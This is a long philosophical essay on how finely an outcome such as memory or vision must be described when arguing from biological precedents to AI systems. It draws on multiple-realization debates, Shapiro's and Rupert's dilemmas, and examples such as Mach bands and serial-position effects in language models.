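# How finely to describe an outcome when arguing from biology to AI

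## Biological precedents and the grain of an outcome

Arguments from biology to artificial intelligence start from something that animals or people do and conclude that a machine could do it too. For example, evolution produced creatures that remember, plan and pursue goals, so engineers may produce machines that do the same, even if the machines contain nothing like a neuron. People reason this way about intelligence, agency, consciousness and the goals that an AI system might acquire in training. A biological precedent is a case in animals, people or evolution that someone offers as evidence about AI. The biological system is the source of the analogy, the AI system is its target, and the trait, ability or behaviour they supposedly share is the outcome.

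Most arguments of this kind go through the same steps, though few authors write all of them out:

1. A biological system has outcome O, and mechanism M produces O there.
2. The AI system lacks M.
3. Mechanisms other than M can also produce O.
4. So the AI system may have O.
5. So the AI system may also have the further properties that go with O in the biological system.

Human memory, for example, relies on neurons and the connections between them. A language model, a program that has learned from a lot of text to predict what comes next, has no neurons of that sort. But other things can store and retrieve information, so the model may have a memory. If it does, perhaps it also confuses similar facts or recalls things that never happened, as people do. This last inference (step 5) is usually the reason for making the argument, because hardly anyone cares whether a machine "has memory" unless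 something follows about how it will behave.

### Multiple realization

Step 3 is meant to answer the objection that there is no reason to expect the outcome if the mechanism is missing. It uses the idea of multiple realization, from the philosophy of mind. Multiple realization occurs when relevantly different mechanisms produce the same outcome, and each of these mechanisms is called a realizer of that outcome.

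In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Hilary Putnam (1975) argued against the theory that every psychological state is a physical-chemical state of the brain. For the theory to hold for pain, mammals, reptiles and octopuses in pain must all share a physical-chemical state that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The same must be true of every other psychological state, so one counterexample would refute the theory, and Putnam proposed hunger. The word "hungry" plainly applies to both mammals and octopuses, but he thought it overwhelmingly probable that the physical states behind their hunger differ.

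If different physical states can realize the same kind of mental state, then the lack of a mammalian brain does not show that an octopus never gets hungry, and the lack of any brain does not show that a machine cannot remember. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* lists the electronic states of a suitably programmed computer alongside the brain states of animals and the green slime of imagined extraterrestrials.

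This only removes an objection. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which applies Putnam to the design of AI systems, calls multiple realizability "an important permission, but not an unlimited license". Silicon may realize a cognitive function if it preserves the relevant causal organization, which a given design may not do. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, warn against moving from the claim that different implementations can fill a role to the claim that any material can. The octopus is a rather modest case because its nervous system, like ours, is made of neurons. Extending the argument to silicon needs separate support.

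It is also odd that the hunger example works so easily. Putnam remarked that we would not count an animal as thirsty unless its behaviour seemed to aim at drinking and stopped once it had drunk. Any animal that passes this test will therefore have roughly the right organization, because that is how we picked it out. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) pressed this point against the hunger example. Humans and octopuses both seek food, but they differ in how they seek it, which foods they seek and under what conditions. We therefore can't say whether a human and an octopus share an outcome until we decide how much detail counts, and Bechtel and Mundale held that this depends on the purpose of the comparison. In an argument about AI, step 5 supplies that purpose, so the details that matter are those that bear on the further property one hopes to infer.

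### A ladder of four grains

Grain is the amount of detail that a category requires of its members. Wheeler (2015), in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, works with two settings. Fine-grained categories depend on the detailed properties that cognitive scientists typically study, and coarse-grained ones ignore them. There are plenty of settings in between, and memory supplies a ladder of four, the middle two of which come from an earlier paper on whether a notebook could be part of someone's mind, by Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*:

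- **Retention:** the system retains information.
- **Contextual retrieval:** it stores information and retrieves it according to context.
- **Serial position:** it also recalls the first and last items of a list best.
- **Neural process:** it does all this through one particular neural process.

Many kinds of systems retain information. *The Role of Cells in Encoding and Storing Information*, a review, describes bacteria that record information by inverting stretches of their DNA, a slime mould that settles on the shortest path through a maze, and fungi that grew better after a severe heat shock if researchers had warmed them beforehand. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* treats memory as a general property of cells. Even a footprint retains information about the shoe that made it. If we know only that a system retains information, we can infer that its past has affected its present state,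 but very little else.

A footprint retains information but lacks contextual retrieval. Wheeler treats contextual retrieval as the minimum for memory, saying that a mechanism without it "simply wouldn't be memory". Many biologists also use the word for retention alone, so "this system has memory" does not by itself establish how finely the outcome is being described. A person who looks things up in a notebook has contextual retrieval, and so does a transformer, the design behind most current language models. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) describes the operation. For each piece of text, the network compares a query with a key for every earlier piece, then returns a mixture of the stored values, weighted by how well the keys match. From contextual retrieval one can infer that what comes back will depend on the cue, which one could not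 infer from retention alone.

If the outcome is described as a serial-position effect, the notebook no longer qualifies, since, as Wheeler points out, there is no obvious reason why the middle of a written list should be harder to look up. People still qualify. Those who took the test in *The Bay Area Verbal Learning Test (BAVLT)* recalled 71.3% of the words from the start of a list, 73.1% from the end and 53.5% from the middle. Results for language models are mixed. Cao and colleagues found no human-like curve at the list lengths they tried, although they asked models to recognize items rather than recall them, and the human curve is usually flatter in recognition too. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), models did produce the U-shaped curve after training on two recall tasks together. Knowing that a system shows this effect gives a fairly specific prediction of where in a list it will fail.

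Even this description omits the delay before the test, which changes the shape of the curve. Wright, Santiago and colleagues (1985), in *Memory processing of serial lists by pigeons, monkeys, and people*, gave all three species lists of four pictures and varied that delay. The curve was U-shaped only at intermediate delays. Memory was best for the last items at the shortest delay and for the first items at the longest. A more careful category would specify the delay, making it finer still, and many more levels of description are possible than the four given here.

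The neural-process rung excludes every language model by definition. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, traced the transformer's bias towards the two ends of its input to two design features that produce it before any training. Causal masking lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, and residual connections carry a position's own content forward past each layer. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found that Mamba, which is not a transformer, also favours the two ends of its input, and attributed the better recall of recent items to decay in the model's internal state. The serial-position outcome therefore has several realizers within AI alone. At the next rung, the neural process, it can have only one, because the category now includes the realizer, so step 3 of the argument is false. However, whatever neuroscientists know about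 that process would apply to any system that did qualify.

Each description includes the one before it, so any system that meets it also meets the earlier ones. Recurrence, meaning the appearance of an outcome in a further system at a given grain, can therefore only fall or stay level as the grain gets finer. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) nests kinds of AI system in this way, and finds the broadest kind too coarse to settle what makes something the same system. Pigeons and people may share the curve through common descent, and a machine may have copied a habit from human data. Independent recurrence, which comes from neither descent nor copying, is better evidence that an outcome arises readily in systems of different kinds.

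A finer description always entails more about the things it covers, but the extra detail may not help predict the property of interest. For example, adding "has a blue casing" to the serial-position description, "recalls the first and last items best", makes it finer but no more useful.

### What grain is not

A coarse category groups many different cases together, but it can still be precise about which cases belong, whereas a vague category leaves that unsettled. Chandaria and colleagues give the standard example from physics, where describing a gas by its temperature and pressure groups together a vast number of molecular arrangements, and the grouping is an exact mathematical operation. "Sorts a list of names" is also exact, and it covers every sorting procedure. "Remembers much as a person does" is vague without being coarse, because it requires a lot of detail but doesn't specify which.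 Making a definition more precise therefore won't fix an outcome that is too coarse. A stricter definition of retention might settle whether footprints count, but it would still include the bacteria.

People also confuse grain with level of organization, which concerns the size of the parts being described (molecules, cells, whole organisms). A molecular description can be coarse and recur across species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice rely on the same molecular signalling pathway to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. When experimenters altered a single protein in this pathway, the animals still had working short-term memory but did not form long-term memories. The larger neural systems of such animals differ a great deal, so moving down a level brought more species under one description, which making a description finer can never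 do. A coarse description can also apply at every level. *On Having No Head* defines memory in terms of changes that experience makes to internal structure, and finds it at all levels of biological organization, from networks inside cells to colonies of organisms.

### The dilemma

Step 5 of the argument is a projection, an inference that a new member of a category has a further property that known members have. A projection is worth making when the category has some predictive gain, meaning that the property is more probable inside the category than outside it. We can then state the problem with biological precedents as three premises and a conclusion.

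Premise 1: Coarse outcomes support little projection.

Premise 2: Fine outcomes rarely recur outside their original setting.

Premise 3: No grain in between does well on both counts.

Conclusion: At no grain does a biological precedent tell us much about an AI system.

Lawrence Shapiro (as recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, each defend a similar dilemma about the categories of psychology. An author can also hide the difficulty by describing the outcome coarsely in step 3 and finely in step 5.

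A little probability shows how the premises fit together. Let F be the further property and O the outcome at some chosen grain. Then

P(F) − P(F | not O) = P(O) × [P(F | O) − P(F | not O)].

On the left is the amount by which the chance that the AI system has O raises the probability of F, compared with knowing that the system lacks O. On the right is the probability of recurrence multiplied by the predictive gain. Both factors have to be reasonably large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coarse outcome has a 0.95 chance of recurring and a gain of 0.02, and a fine one a 0.01 chance and a gain of 0.7. The products are 0.019 and 0.007, so neither is of much use. (Tests may already have shown that the system has O, in which case the first factor is 1. But then the tests have established step 4, and the precedent has not.)

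These figures describe the two ends of the ladder and leave the middle open. An intermediate outcome with a 0.5 chance of recurring and a predictive gain of 0.5 would give a product of 0.25, and the precedent would be well worth having. With 0.1 for each, the product would be 0.01, and the dilemma would stand. The dilemma therefore depends on the empirical claim that no intermediate description does well. As a matter of logic, recurrence cannot become more likely as descriptions get finer, but how fast its probability falls and how soon the predictive gain arrives depend on the particular outcome and system.

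The ends are less tidy than the premises suggest. Putnam noted that virtually identical structures evolved in the eyes of octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cells, which looks like a detailed outcome that recurred. The similarity breaks down in finer detail, where the philosopher Mark Couch, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists differences in visual pigments, retinas and ways of focusing. Rupert gives an example that includes machines. A system can locate a sound by using the distance between two receptors, whether they are human ears or a robot's sound receptors. Rupert counts this as fairly fine-grained, and it supports a definite prediction, since moving the receptors apart without recalibration should make the estimates less accurate. If engineers copied the method from animals, the recurrence is not independent, but it still shows that a detailed outcome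 can occur in a machine and be informative there. Only a count of cases could settle how common such outcomes are.

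## The dilemma in its two main published forms

The two best-known versions of the dilemma come from outside AI. Lawrence Shapiro published his in 2000, in a dispute over whether different physical mechanisms produce the same mental states. Rupert published his in 2004 and 2013, in a dispute over whether a notebook can be part of someone's memory. In both disputes, one side claims that two unlike systems share an outcome, and the critic asks what else we could learn about one system from the other.

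### Shapiro on corkscrews and eyes

Shapiro's argument uses causally relevant properties, meaning those that enable a thing to perform its function. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour do not count as different realizations of a corkscrew, because colour doesn't help pull a cork. Shapiro thought the same of a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one, writing that, relative to the properties that suit them to removing corks, "they are identical" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

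A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one look like a better pair. The waiter's model is a single lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, while the winged model has two arms that turn a gear. But then, Shapiro argued, we have two kinds of thing, and hardly any laws hold of both. The whole dilemma runs as follows:

- If two realizers share their causally relevant properties, they are not different realizations.
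- If they do not share them, few laws are true of both, and we have little reason to put them in one category.

Shapiro calls the laws that remain "numbingly dull". Every mousetrap can catch mice, and camera eyes and compound eyes both let their owners see. Such laws predict nothing, because we must know that an organ lets its owner see before we can call it an eye.

Jaegwon Kim had made a similar argument in 1992. He held that science sorts things by their causal powers, and that each instance of a mental state has exactly the powers of whatever physically realizes it. If the physical states that realize pain in people and in octopuses have different powers, then "pain" that covers both is not a proper scientific category.

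Colin Klein later gave an example from materials science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Steel and glass can both be brittle, but few if any discoveries about brittle steel carry over to brittle glass. If "has a memory" is like "is brittle" in this respect, we may learn next to nothing about a machine that has a memory from a century of research on human memory.

If realizers share their causally relevant properties, that is awkward for philosophers who want to find many different realizers of the same state, but it need not worry someone who argues from biology to AI. If a silicon chip shared with brain tissue every property that matters for storing memories, Shapiro would say that the two realize memory in the same way, as the steel and aluminium corkscrews realize a corkscrew. Whatever depends on those properties in the brain should then hold for the chip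 too, which is all step 5 of the argument requires. The hard part would be showing that the chip shares those properties.

Shapiro still saw a use for talking about eyes in general. Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, quotes him as saying that comparing a camera eye with a compound eye helps a researcher find out which properties of the camera eye matter for seeing. A coarse category can therefore be useful for planning research even if it supports no predictions. Rosenberg thought this conceded too much, because such a category only groups things that need explaining, without explaining any of them.

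Rosenberg also argued that we should expect realizers with relevant differences in biology. Natural selection favours variants for their effects, so it cannot distinguish between two structures with the same effect. For example, all genes seemed to be made of DNA until biologists discovered retroviruses, whose genes are made of RNA. They later discovered prions, proteins that pass on their shape. Rosenberg counts all three as molecules with a hereditary function. If he is right, biology makes step 3 of the argument (other mechanisms can produce the outcome) more plausible and step 5 (the further properties come along too) less plausible.

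### When realizers really differ

To use Shapiro's dilemma, we need some way to tell real differences between realizers from trivial ones. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, published in 2016, offer a test with four conditions. Things of types A and B are different realizers of one kind if:

1. One scientific classification puts A and B in the same kind.
2. Another classification puts them in different kinds.
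3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first.
4. The differences between them are more than the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

A red corkscrew and a blue one fail the third condition, since colour has nothing to do with being a corkscrew. Two corkscrews whose handles differ slightly in length pass the third condition but fail the fourth. So do the wings of two crows with different numbers of feathers, an example from Polger and Shapiro's *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*. Their slogan for cases that meet all the conditions is "differently the same".

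Many famous cases of multiple realization fail. In one experiment, researchers rerouted the nerves of unborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, apparently with a different realizer for vision, but they did worse than normal ferrets at telling visual patterns apart. Polger and Shapiro therefore deny that the two groups share the same visual function.

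According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro and Polger rejected camera eyes and compound eyes as an example in 2012. Their reason was that the two kinds of eye do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, and do different things when described finely, because they respond to different ranges of light. By 2016 they had revised the test, and the eyes passed. As with hunger in people and octopuses, whether the eyes qualify depends on how much detail counts.

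Kenneth Aizawa has argued that Shapiro's dilemma leaves out an important possibility, in which several differences cancel out. For example, a wire's electrical resistance is proportional to its length and inversely proportional to its cross-section, so a second wire with double the length and double the cross-section has exactly the same resistance. The two wires differ in properties that are causally relevant to resistance, yet they share a very specific outcome. A law that isn't dull also holds of both, because the same voltage will drive the same current through each.

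In a comment on Polger and Shapiro's article, Aizawa suggests a biological example, the reflex that steadies our view when we turn our heads. It must keep working as the head grows from infancy to adulthood. Polger and Shapiro replied that philosophers never had this kind of variation in mind when they used multiple realization to keep psychology separate from neuroscience. That may be so, but it doesn't matter for prediction, because if compensating differences leave a detailed outcome intact, whatever depends only on that outcome carries over.

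### Mach bands in crabs and mammals

Weiskopf's *The functional unity of special science kinds* (2011) took up Shapiro's example and argued that very different eyes have more in common than the ability to see. Where a dim area shades gradually into a bright one, people see an illusory dark stripe at the dim end of the gradient and an illusory light stripe at the bright end. These stripes are called Mach bands, and Weiskopf lists primates, cats and horseshoe crabs among the animals that perceive them.

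The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, in which each active receptor dampens the signals of its neighbours. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could produce stripes. Suppose that a row of receptors receives light in the amounts 10, 10, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 20, 20, and that each receptor passes on its own amount minus a fifth of the sum of its two neighbours' amounts. The outputs near the two ends of the gradient are then:

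- well inside the dim area: 10 − 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 6
- at the edge of the dim area: 10 − 0.2 × (10 + 12) = 5.6
- at the edge of the bright area: 20 − 0.2 × (18 + 20) = 12.4
- well inside the bright area: 20 − 0.2 × (20 + 20) = 12

The signal dips just before the gradient and peaks just after it, which matches the dark stripe and the light one.

Horseshoe crabs and mammals carry out this operation with quite different parts. The crab has a compound eye of about 1,000 units. Nerve fibres run sideways between neighbouring units in what one anatomist called a "seemingly random tangle", and the transmitter is histamine. In mammals, the inhibition seems to start in the horizontal cells, which link neighbouring rods and cones in a highly specific pattern. These cells use GABA as their transmitter and also connect directly to one another electrically. The crab's cells inhibit themselves as well as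 their neighbours, whereas horizontal cells do not inhibit themselves. Weiskopf concludes that, by the standards neurobiologists normally use, these are different kinds of mechanism.

If the standard explanation is right, we can predict that any visual system that uses lateral inhibition will exaggerate the contrast at the ends of a gradient, whatever cells it uses. This regularity holds across both mechanisms and does not follow from the definition of an eye. That is enough to show that Shapiro's inference fails as a general rule, because realizers can differ in their relevant properties and still obey an interesting common law.

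Shapiro could reply that lateral inhibition is itself the relevant property, so crabs and mammals produce the bands in the same way, though he in fact took its recurrence as a sign that few designs for vision are possible. Weiskopf objects that we would then be counting any two mechanisms as physically alike merely because they fit the same functional description. This dispute hardly matters for predicting what a new system will do, because the prediction holds for both animals whoever is right.

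The example gives much less support to the coarse category "eye". The prediction depends on the narrower category "visual system with lateral inhibition", and on the standard explanation we would have no reason to expect Mach bands in an eye without lateral inhibition. This category still covers very different tissues, so it is narrower than "organ for seeing" but broader than "mammalian retina". We can't infer from one such category how many others there are.

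Weiskopf's examples also include silicon retinas, which engineers have built with lateral inhibition and whose electrical responses resemble those of biological retinas. But a silicon retina contains no neurotransmitters, so a drug that blocks their release would have no effect on it. We can therefore apply what we know about how retinas respond to edges to the chip, but not what we know about how they respond to drugs. The engineers included the inhibition on purpose, so the silicon retina is not a case of independent recurrence.

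Weiskopf himself warns that lateral inhibition may not explain Mach bands. The inhibition may not reach as far across the retina as some related contrast effects do, and people do not seem to see Mach bands at sharp edges. But the calculation above implies that the stripes should be stronger at a sharp edge than on a gradient. If the light jumps straight from 10 to 20, the outputs on either side of the jump are 4 and 14, so the dip and the peak are both larger.

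Weiskopf points out that even if the standard explanation fails, crabs and mammals would still share lateral inhibition, and it would still have different realizers. He expects that whatever does produce the bands will also raise the question of multiple realization. But the shared mechanism would no longer be linked to the illusion, and that link made the example so useful against Shapiro.

### Rupert on notebooks

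In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, much as another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook entry is one of Otto's beliefs. They added that using the word "belief" this broadly gives a category that is "more useful in explanation". In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Rupert tests this last claim on memory and finds that it isn't true whether memory is described in detail or loosely.

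A detailed description of human memory includes the generation effect, which is that people remember material better when they have made up their own connections within it. Rupert cites an experiment by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower in which people learned pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball". One group read a ready-made sentence for each pair, such as "The cow chased the ball", and a second group made up its own sentences. When later given only the word "cow", the second group was significantly better at recalling "ball".

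Rupert then imagines the same experiment with notebooks. The experimenter writes the pairs and sentences into each person's notebook, using ready-made sentences for some people and their own sentences for others. Everyone can look up the answers in their notebook during the test, so there is no reason to expect the groups to differ. Rupert also considers letting people do the writing themselves, which might help them find the right page in a messy notebook. But that advantage would disappear if they wrote every pair on one page.

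Human memory also suffers from interference. Suppose people learn a list of married couples, including John and Sally, and then learn that the couples have divorced and John is now married to Mary. They learn the new pairs more slowly than the old ones because the old pairs interfere. Someone who writes down both lists avoids this problem by reading the answer from the new one.

Rupert did not run the notebook experiments, but their results are hard to doubt for ordinary paper notebooks. He allows that someone might build an external store that showed these effects. Even then, the effects would be optional, whereas people who rely on their own memories cannot avoid them. This distinction is also useful for AI. A chatbot might forget the middle of a list only because a user told it to behave like a forgetful person, and that would be optional in Rupert's sense. The transformer's bias towards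 the two ends of its input is not optional, because it comes from the design.

The alternative is to describe memory so loosely that a person remembers something whenever they have some access to the information. Otto's notebook then counts as memory, but a man who lives in a library would also remember everything in its books, and Rupert asks what saying so would explain about him. He might answer questions that other people get wrong, but most people could find the answers too, given enough time. To explain why one person succeeds and another fails, we would need to know what kind of access each has, which the loose description leaves out.

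In his 2013 paper, Rupert compares the word "memory" to the phrase "Bell Labs research", a handy label for everything that came out of one company's laboratories. Nobody thinks those inventions share some deep property. He adds that hundreds of scientists attended a conference on memory in 2011 and, as far as he could tell, none reported research on memory in general. Michaelian (2011), in *Is memory a natural kind?*, also concludes that memory is not a natural kind, and argues that we should distinguish kinds of memory by the systems behind them.

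In 2013 Rupert writes that human memory systems probably differ from one another at least as much as they differ from systems that have nothing to do with memory. This is in some tension with his 2004 paper, where he pointed to "substantial coherence" among human memory systems, partly because similar mathematical curves fit much of the data on learning and forgetting. If those curves do hold across most human memory systems, then "human memory" supports at least some predictions, and is less like "Bell Labs research" than he suggested in 2013.

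### Adjusting and extending a model

Rupert accepts a broad category as genuine if scientists can "tweak and extend" an existing model to cover new cases. They start with a model that works for a typical example, then try it on a related case, changing parameter values or adding a term where necessary. The two cases belong to one kind if their models still share many elements, with similar relations between them, but not if scientists have to start again with a new model.

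For example, suppose the forgetting curve is R = a × t^(−b), where R is the share of a list that someone recalls after time t. A researcher can fit the model to quicker or slower forgetters by changing a and b, so their memories would pass the test. A notebook entry stays fully readable until its owner loses the notebook. No values of a and b give a curve of that shape, so this model at least does not extend to notebooks.

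The test usefully depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so a machine with no neurons could pass it. It leaves room for disagreement, because a modeller can make one model cover almost anything by adding enough terms, and Rupert gives no exact limit. Wheeler objects instead that Rupert starts by treating natural kinds as whatever categories successful sciences use in their explanations, but the test seems to require more than that.

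Wheeler also imagines a person who stores and retrieves information normally but does not show the generation effect. He thinks psychologists would still say that this person has a memory, and concludes that the generation effect is not essential to memory. Rupert replies that what psychologists would say doesn't matter, and that we would still have to find a property that this person shares with everyone else and that helps explain the behaviour of both. Rupert seems right as far as prediction goes, since knowing only that the person "has a memory" doesn't tell us which of the usual experimental results to expect.

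### Symbols on paper, and Martians

Wheeler thinks that some detailed psychological categories do apply outside the head. He starts from William Bechtel's proposal that people manage logic, mathematics and language using a brain that works as a network, good at recognizing patterns, with help from symbols outside the body, such as a line of algebra on paper. The symbols supply the strict structure, and the network learns to respond to it. Wheeler argues that the person and the paper together form a physical symbol system, a device that combines and manipulates symbols according to rules that depend on their structure. Psychologists have studied such systems in detail for decades, and part of this one is outside the head.

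Wheeler then uses the same example to defend a coarse category. The arrangements for logic, mathematics and language differ, but they all contain structured symbols and rules for handling them. Because of this overlap, he thinks "physical symbol system" should pass Rupert's own test and count as a genuine broad kind.

Bechtel seems to place the thinking entirely inside the person, and Wheeler's reading also requires a suitable symbol system to be sufficient for the abilities in question. Even if we accept both parts of Wheeler's argument, it gives limited support to precedents for AI. People invented the symbols and still do part of the algebra, so the example shows a human ability extending onto the page, whereas a biological precedent needs the ability to appear in a separate system.

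Mark Sprevak described an intuition that counts against Rupert's position. Suppose we met intelligent Martians. Their pain might fade at a different rate from ours, and their learning speeds and reaction times might differ too. Intuitively, they could still have minds. If so, categories such as memory and pain must be coarse enough to include both them and us. Rupert answers that we have this intuition only because the Martians behave like us, and that calling their inner states "memories" might be convenient without telling us anything about how those states work. He proposes leaving the question open until we actually find Martians.

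Sprevak used the Martians to challenge the conclusion that notebooks can be parts of minds, in an argument that Wheeler sets out. Clark and Chalmers hold that if something would count as part of a mind when it was inside the head, it should also count when it is outside. Suppose your computer has a program that can calculate the dates of the Mayan calendar for the next five thousand years, and you have never used or even heard of it. Suppose also that a Martian has an equivalent program in its head. If we are generous enough to count that program as part of the Martian's mind, then by the same reasoning the one on your computer is part of yours, which is absurd.

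Wheeler responds by denying that the program belongs to the Martian's mind, since it sits unused and has no connection to anything the Martian perceives, wants or believes. Being inside a head isn't enough, he points out, since our own heads contain cells that hold neurons in place and feed them. This is a sensible answer, but it adds the requirement that a part be integrated with the rest of the mind, which makes the category finer. The Martian intuition gave us no reason to think that the original, very coarse category would support predictions, and Wheeler has to narrow it just to exclude the calendar program.

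### Which premises the two forms support

Shapiro's argument mainly supports Premise 1 of the general dilemma, that coarse outcomes support little projection. It has little bearing on Premise 2, that fine outcomes rarely recur outside their original setting, because two systems can share their causally relevant properties and still be made of different materials.

Rupert supports Premise 1 with his library example and his comparison with Bell Labs. He supports Premise 2 with the generation effect and interference, but only for one rather easy case, a paper notebook. A notebook does nothing until somebody reads it, so its lack of human memory effects is weak evidence about a system that learns and retrieves things itself.

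Premise 3, that no grain in between does well on both counts, gets the least support. Rupert considers "mid-grained" categories such as declarative memory (memory for facts and events). He argues that if we define declarative memory by the detailed results that psychologists use it to explain, external stores are unlikely to have it. If we define it more loosely, the doubts about memory in general apply again. This is a reason to expect other mid-grained categories to fail too, but it rests on one category and on the same kind of target. Lateral inhibition counts against Premise 3, because it has recurred in crabs, mammals and silicon and still lets us predict how each will respond to an edge.

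## Proving recurrence at one grain and concluding at another

Arguing from biology to AI is hard at any single grain, so an author may be tempted to use two, describing the outcome loosely when showing that a machine has it and in detail when predicting what the machine will do. Bechtel and Mundale found a similar switch in the debate over multiple realization. They argued that philosophers had sorted mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which made multiple realization look much more common than it is.

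### Coarse minds and fine brains

In Putnam's hunger example, philosophers overlook the differences in how people and octopuses feed but count every difference in anatomy when they compare the brains, so they find one mental state that goes with two kinds of brain state. Bechtel and Mundale recommend using the same standard for both comparisons. The hunger and the brain activity then either both match across the two animals, under a coarse standard, or both differ, under a fine one, so each mental state goes with one kind of brain state.

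They support this by looking at how neuroscientists classify brains. At the start of the twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas by cell type and the thickness of the cell layers. He compared 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to what he took to be the corresponding area in each. He could not have done this if every difference between a monkey's brain and a person's had ruled out a match.

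Research on vision relies on similar comparisons. Daniel Felleman and David van Essen distinguished 32 areas in the visual cortex of the macaque, and the point of such work is to understand human vision. Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin studied brain damage in monkeys and proposed two main routes for visual information, one for what an object is and one for where it is. Monkeys with damage to part of the "where" route could not use a visual landmark to choose a location. Researchers later applied the division to people. It turned out to be too simple, because about a third of the possible connections between the 32 areas exist, and the routes exchange a lot of information. But Bechtel and Mundale think it unlikely that anyone would have proposed the division from behaviour alone.

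Neuroscientists want to know what damage to a brain area will do, and for that purpose a coarse classification has worked well across individuals and species. This is some evidence against Premise 1 of the dilemma, that coarse outcomes support little projection to new cases.

However, all of these species are mammals, and they inherited much of their brain structure from common ancestors. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, objects that inherited similarities are the wrong evidence for deciding whether a trait can have different realizers, and that we should look at brains that acquired the trait separately. The objection matters even more for AI, which shares no ancestors with these species. Bechtel and Mundale limited their claim to organic life.

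### Can we match the grain of two taxonomies?

The advice to keep grain constant is hard to follow in practice. In a blog post called *What is "the grain problem"?*, Kenneth Aizawa lists psychological categories that get steadily finer, from vision to colour vision, trichromatic vision and normal trichromatic vision. He then asks which brain categories get finer in step with them. The series "brain cell, neuron, pyramidal cell" also gets steadily finer, but its members don't correspond to those kinds of vision.

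In the comments, Pete Mandik suggested a better pairing, which matches seeing with all visual processing beyond the retina, identifying objects by sight with processing in the "what" route, and identifying them by colour with processing in one area of that route. Aizawa replied that Bechtel and Mundale need a scale that works across species, with one setting coarse enough to group human and octopus brains together and another fine enough for one person's hunger at one moment.

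Zerilli (2016), in *Multiple realization and the commensurability of taxonomies*, concludes that the advice can't be followed as worded, because two taxonomies need not have a common scale. A librarian can sort books by subject or by binding. "Detective novel" is finer than "novel", and "green paperback" is finer than "paperback", but it makes no sense to ask whether "novel" is as fine as "paperback". Similarly, we can't say whether "hunger" is as fine as "activity in the hypothalamus".

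Matching categories by the animals they cover gives no evidence against multiple realization. If we count a brain category as being as coarse as "hunger" when it includes all and only the animals that get hungry, each mental category will correspond to one brain category because we chose them that way. Zerilli similarly objects that the advice wrongly suggests that following it virtually guarantees the identity of mind and brain. He thinks we need a principled way to decide which differences between two cases matter, and he reads Shapiro's dilemma as an attempt to provide one.

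### One function, several mechanisms

Even if we matched the grains, a single function might still have several realizers. Bechtel and Mundale point out that researchers expect damage to a given brain area to have the same effect in anyone. Aizawa replied in another post, *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, that a function can have one location and still have many realizers. A car's tailpipe is always at the end of the exhaust system, but manufacturers make tailpipes in many ways. Similarly, the first visual area of the cortex (V1) might do the same job in everyone even if its cells are arranged differently from person to person.

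Commenters objected that Bechtel and Mundale were describing what neuroscientists assume in practice, and that a possibility doesn't refute this. They also pointed out that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by how the cells are organized. Aizawa therefore needs evidence of actual variation, and he and Gillett supply some in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel pushed fine electrodes through V1, they found cells that responded most strongly to lines at different angles, and the arrangement of these cells varied between animals of the same species. Later imaging also showed differences between individuals. Aizawa and Gillett admit that nobody can yet connect such differences to a particular psychological ability. Two monkeys with different wiring may therefore also see slightly differently, as Bechtel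 and Mundale would expect.

Colour vision is a clearer example of how whether two outcomes count as the same depends on how finely they are described. *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (Aizawa, 2022) compares men whose red-sensitive pigments differ in a single amino acid. The two pigments respond best to slightly different wavelengths, but men with either one can have normal colour vision, judged by whether they can read the numerals on standard test plates. Bechtel and Mundale could answer that this test is coarse, and that a finer one would show that men with different pigments distinguish colours slightly differently.

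Aizawa therefore adds transducin, a protein that passes the signal on after the pigment has absorbed light. By then the pigments have already responded differently to different wavelengths, so a variant of transducin should not change which colours someone can tell apart. If he is right, a finer test of colour discrimination would not separate people with different variants, and Bechtel and Mundale's answer fails. But he infers from known mutations that such harmless variation is likely, and does not report tests of people who have it.

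Weiskopf describes a study in which Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated a small circuit that produces a digestive rhythm in lobsters, varying the connections between its three neurons. About 20% of the simulated networks produced roughly the right rhythm. Only 11% of these passed a stricter test based on recordings from real lobsters, so describing the outcome more finely ruled out most of the realizers but still left 452,516. Polger and Shapiro might call this ordinary variation within one kind of realizer, since all the networks have the same basic design.

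A description of everything a brain does might leave far fewer candidates. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* argues that brain functions also involve speed, metabolism and cells' ability to modify themselves, and that few materials could do all of this together. It suggests that other materials are more likely to have "extremely specific capacities" under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter for those. An outcome can therefore be described in detail in one respect and still be compatible with many mechanisms.

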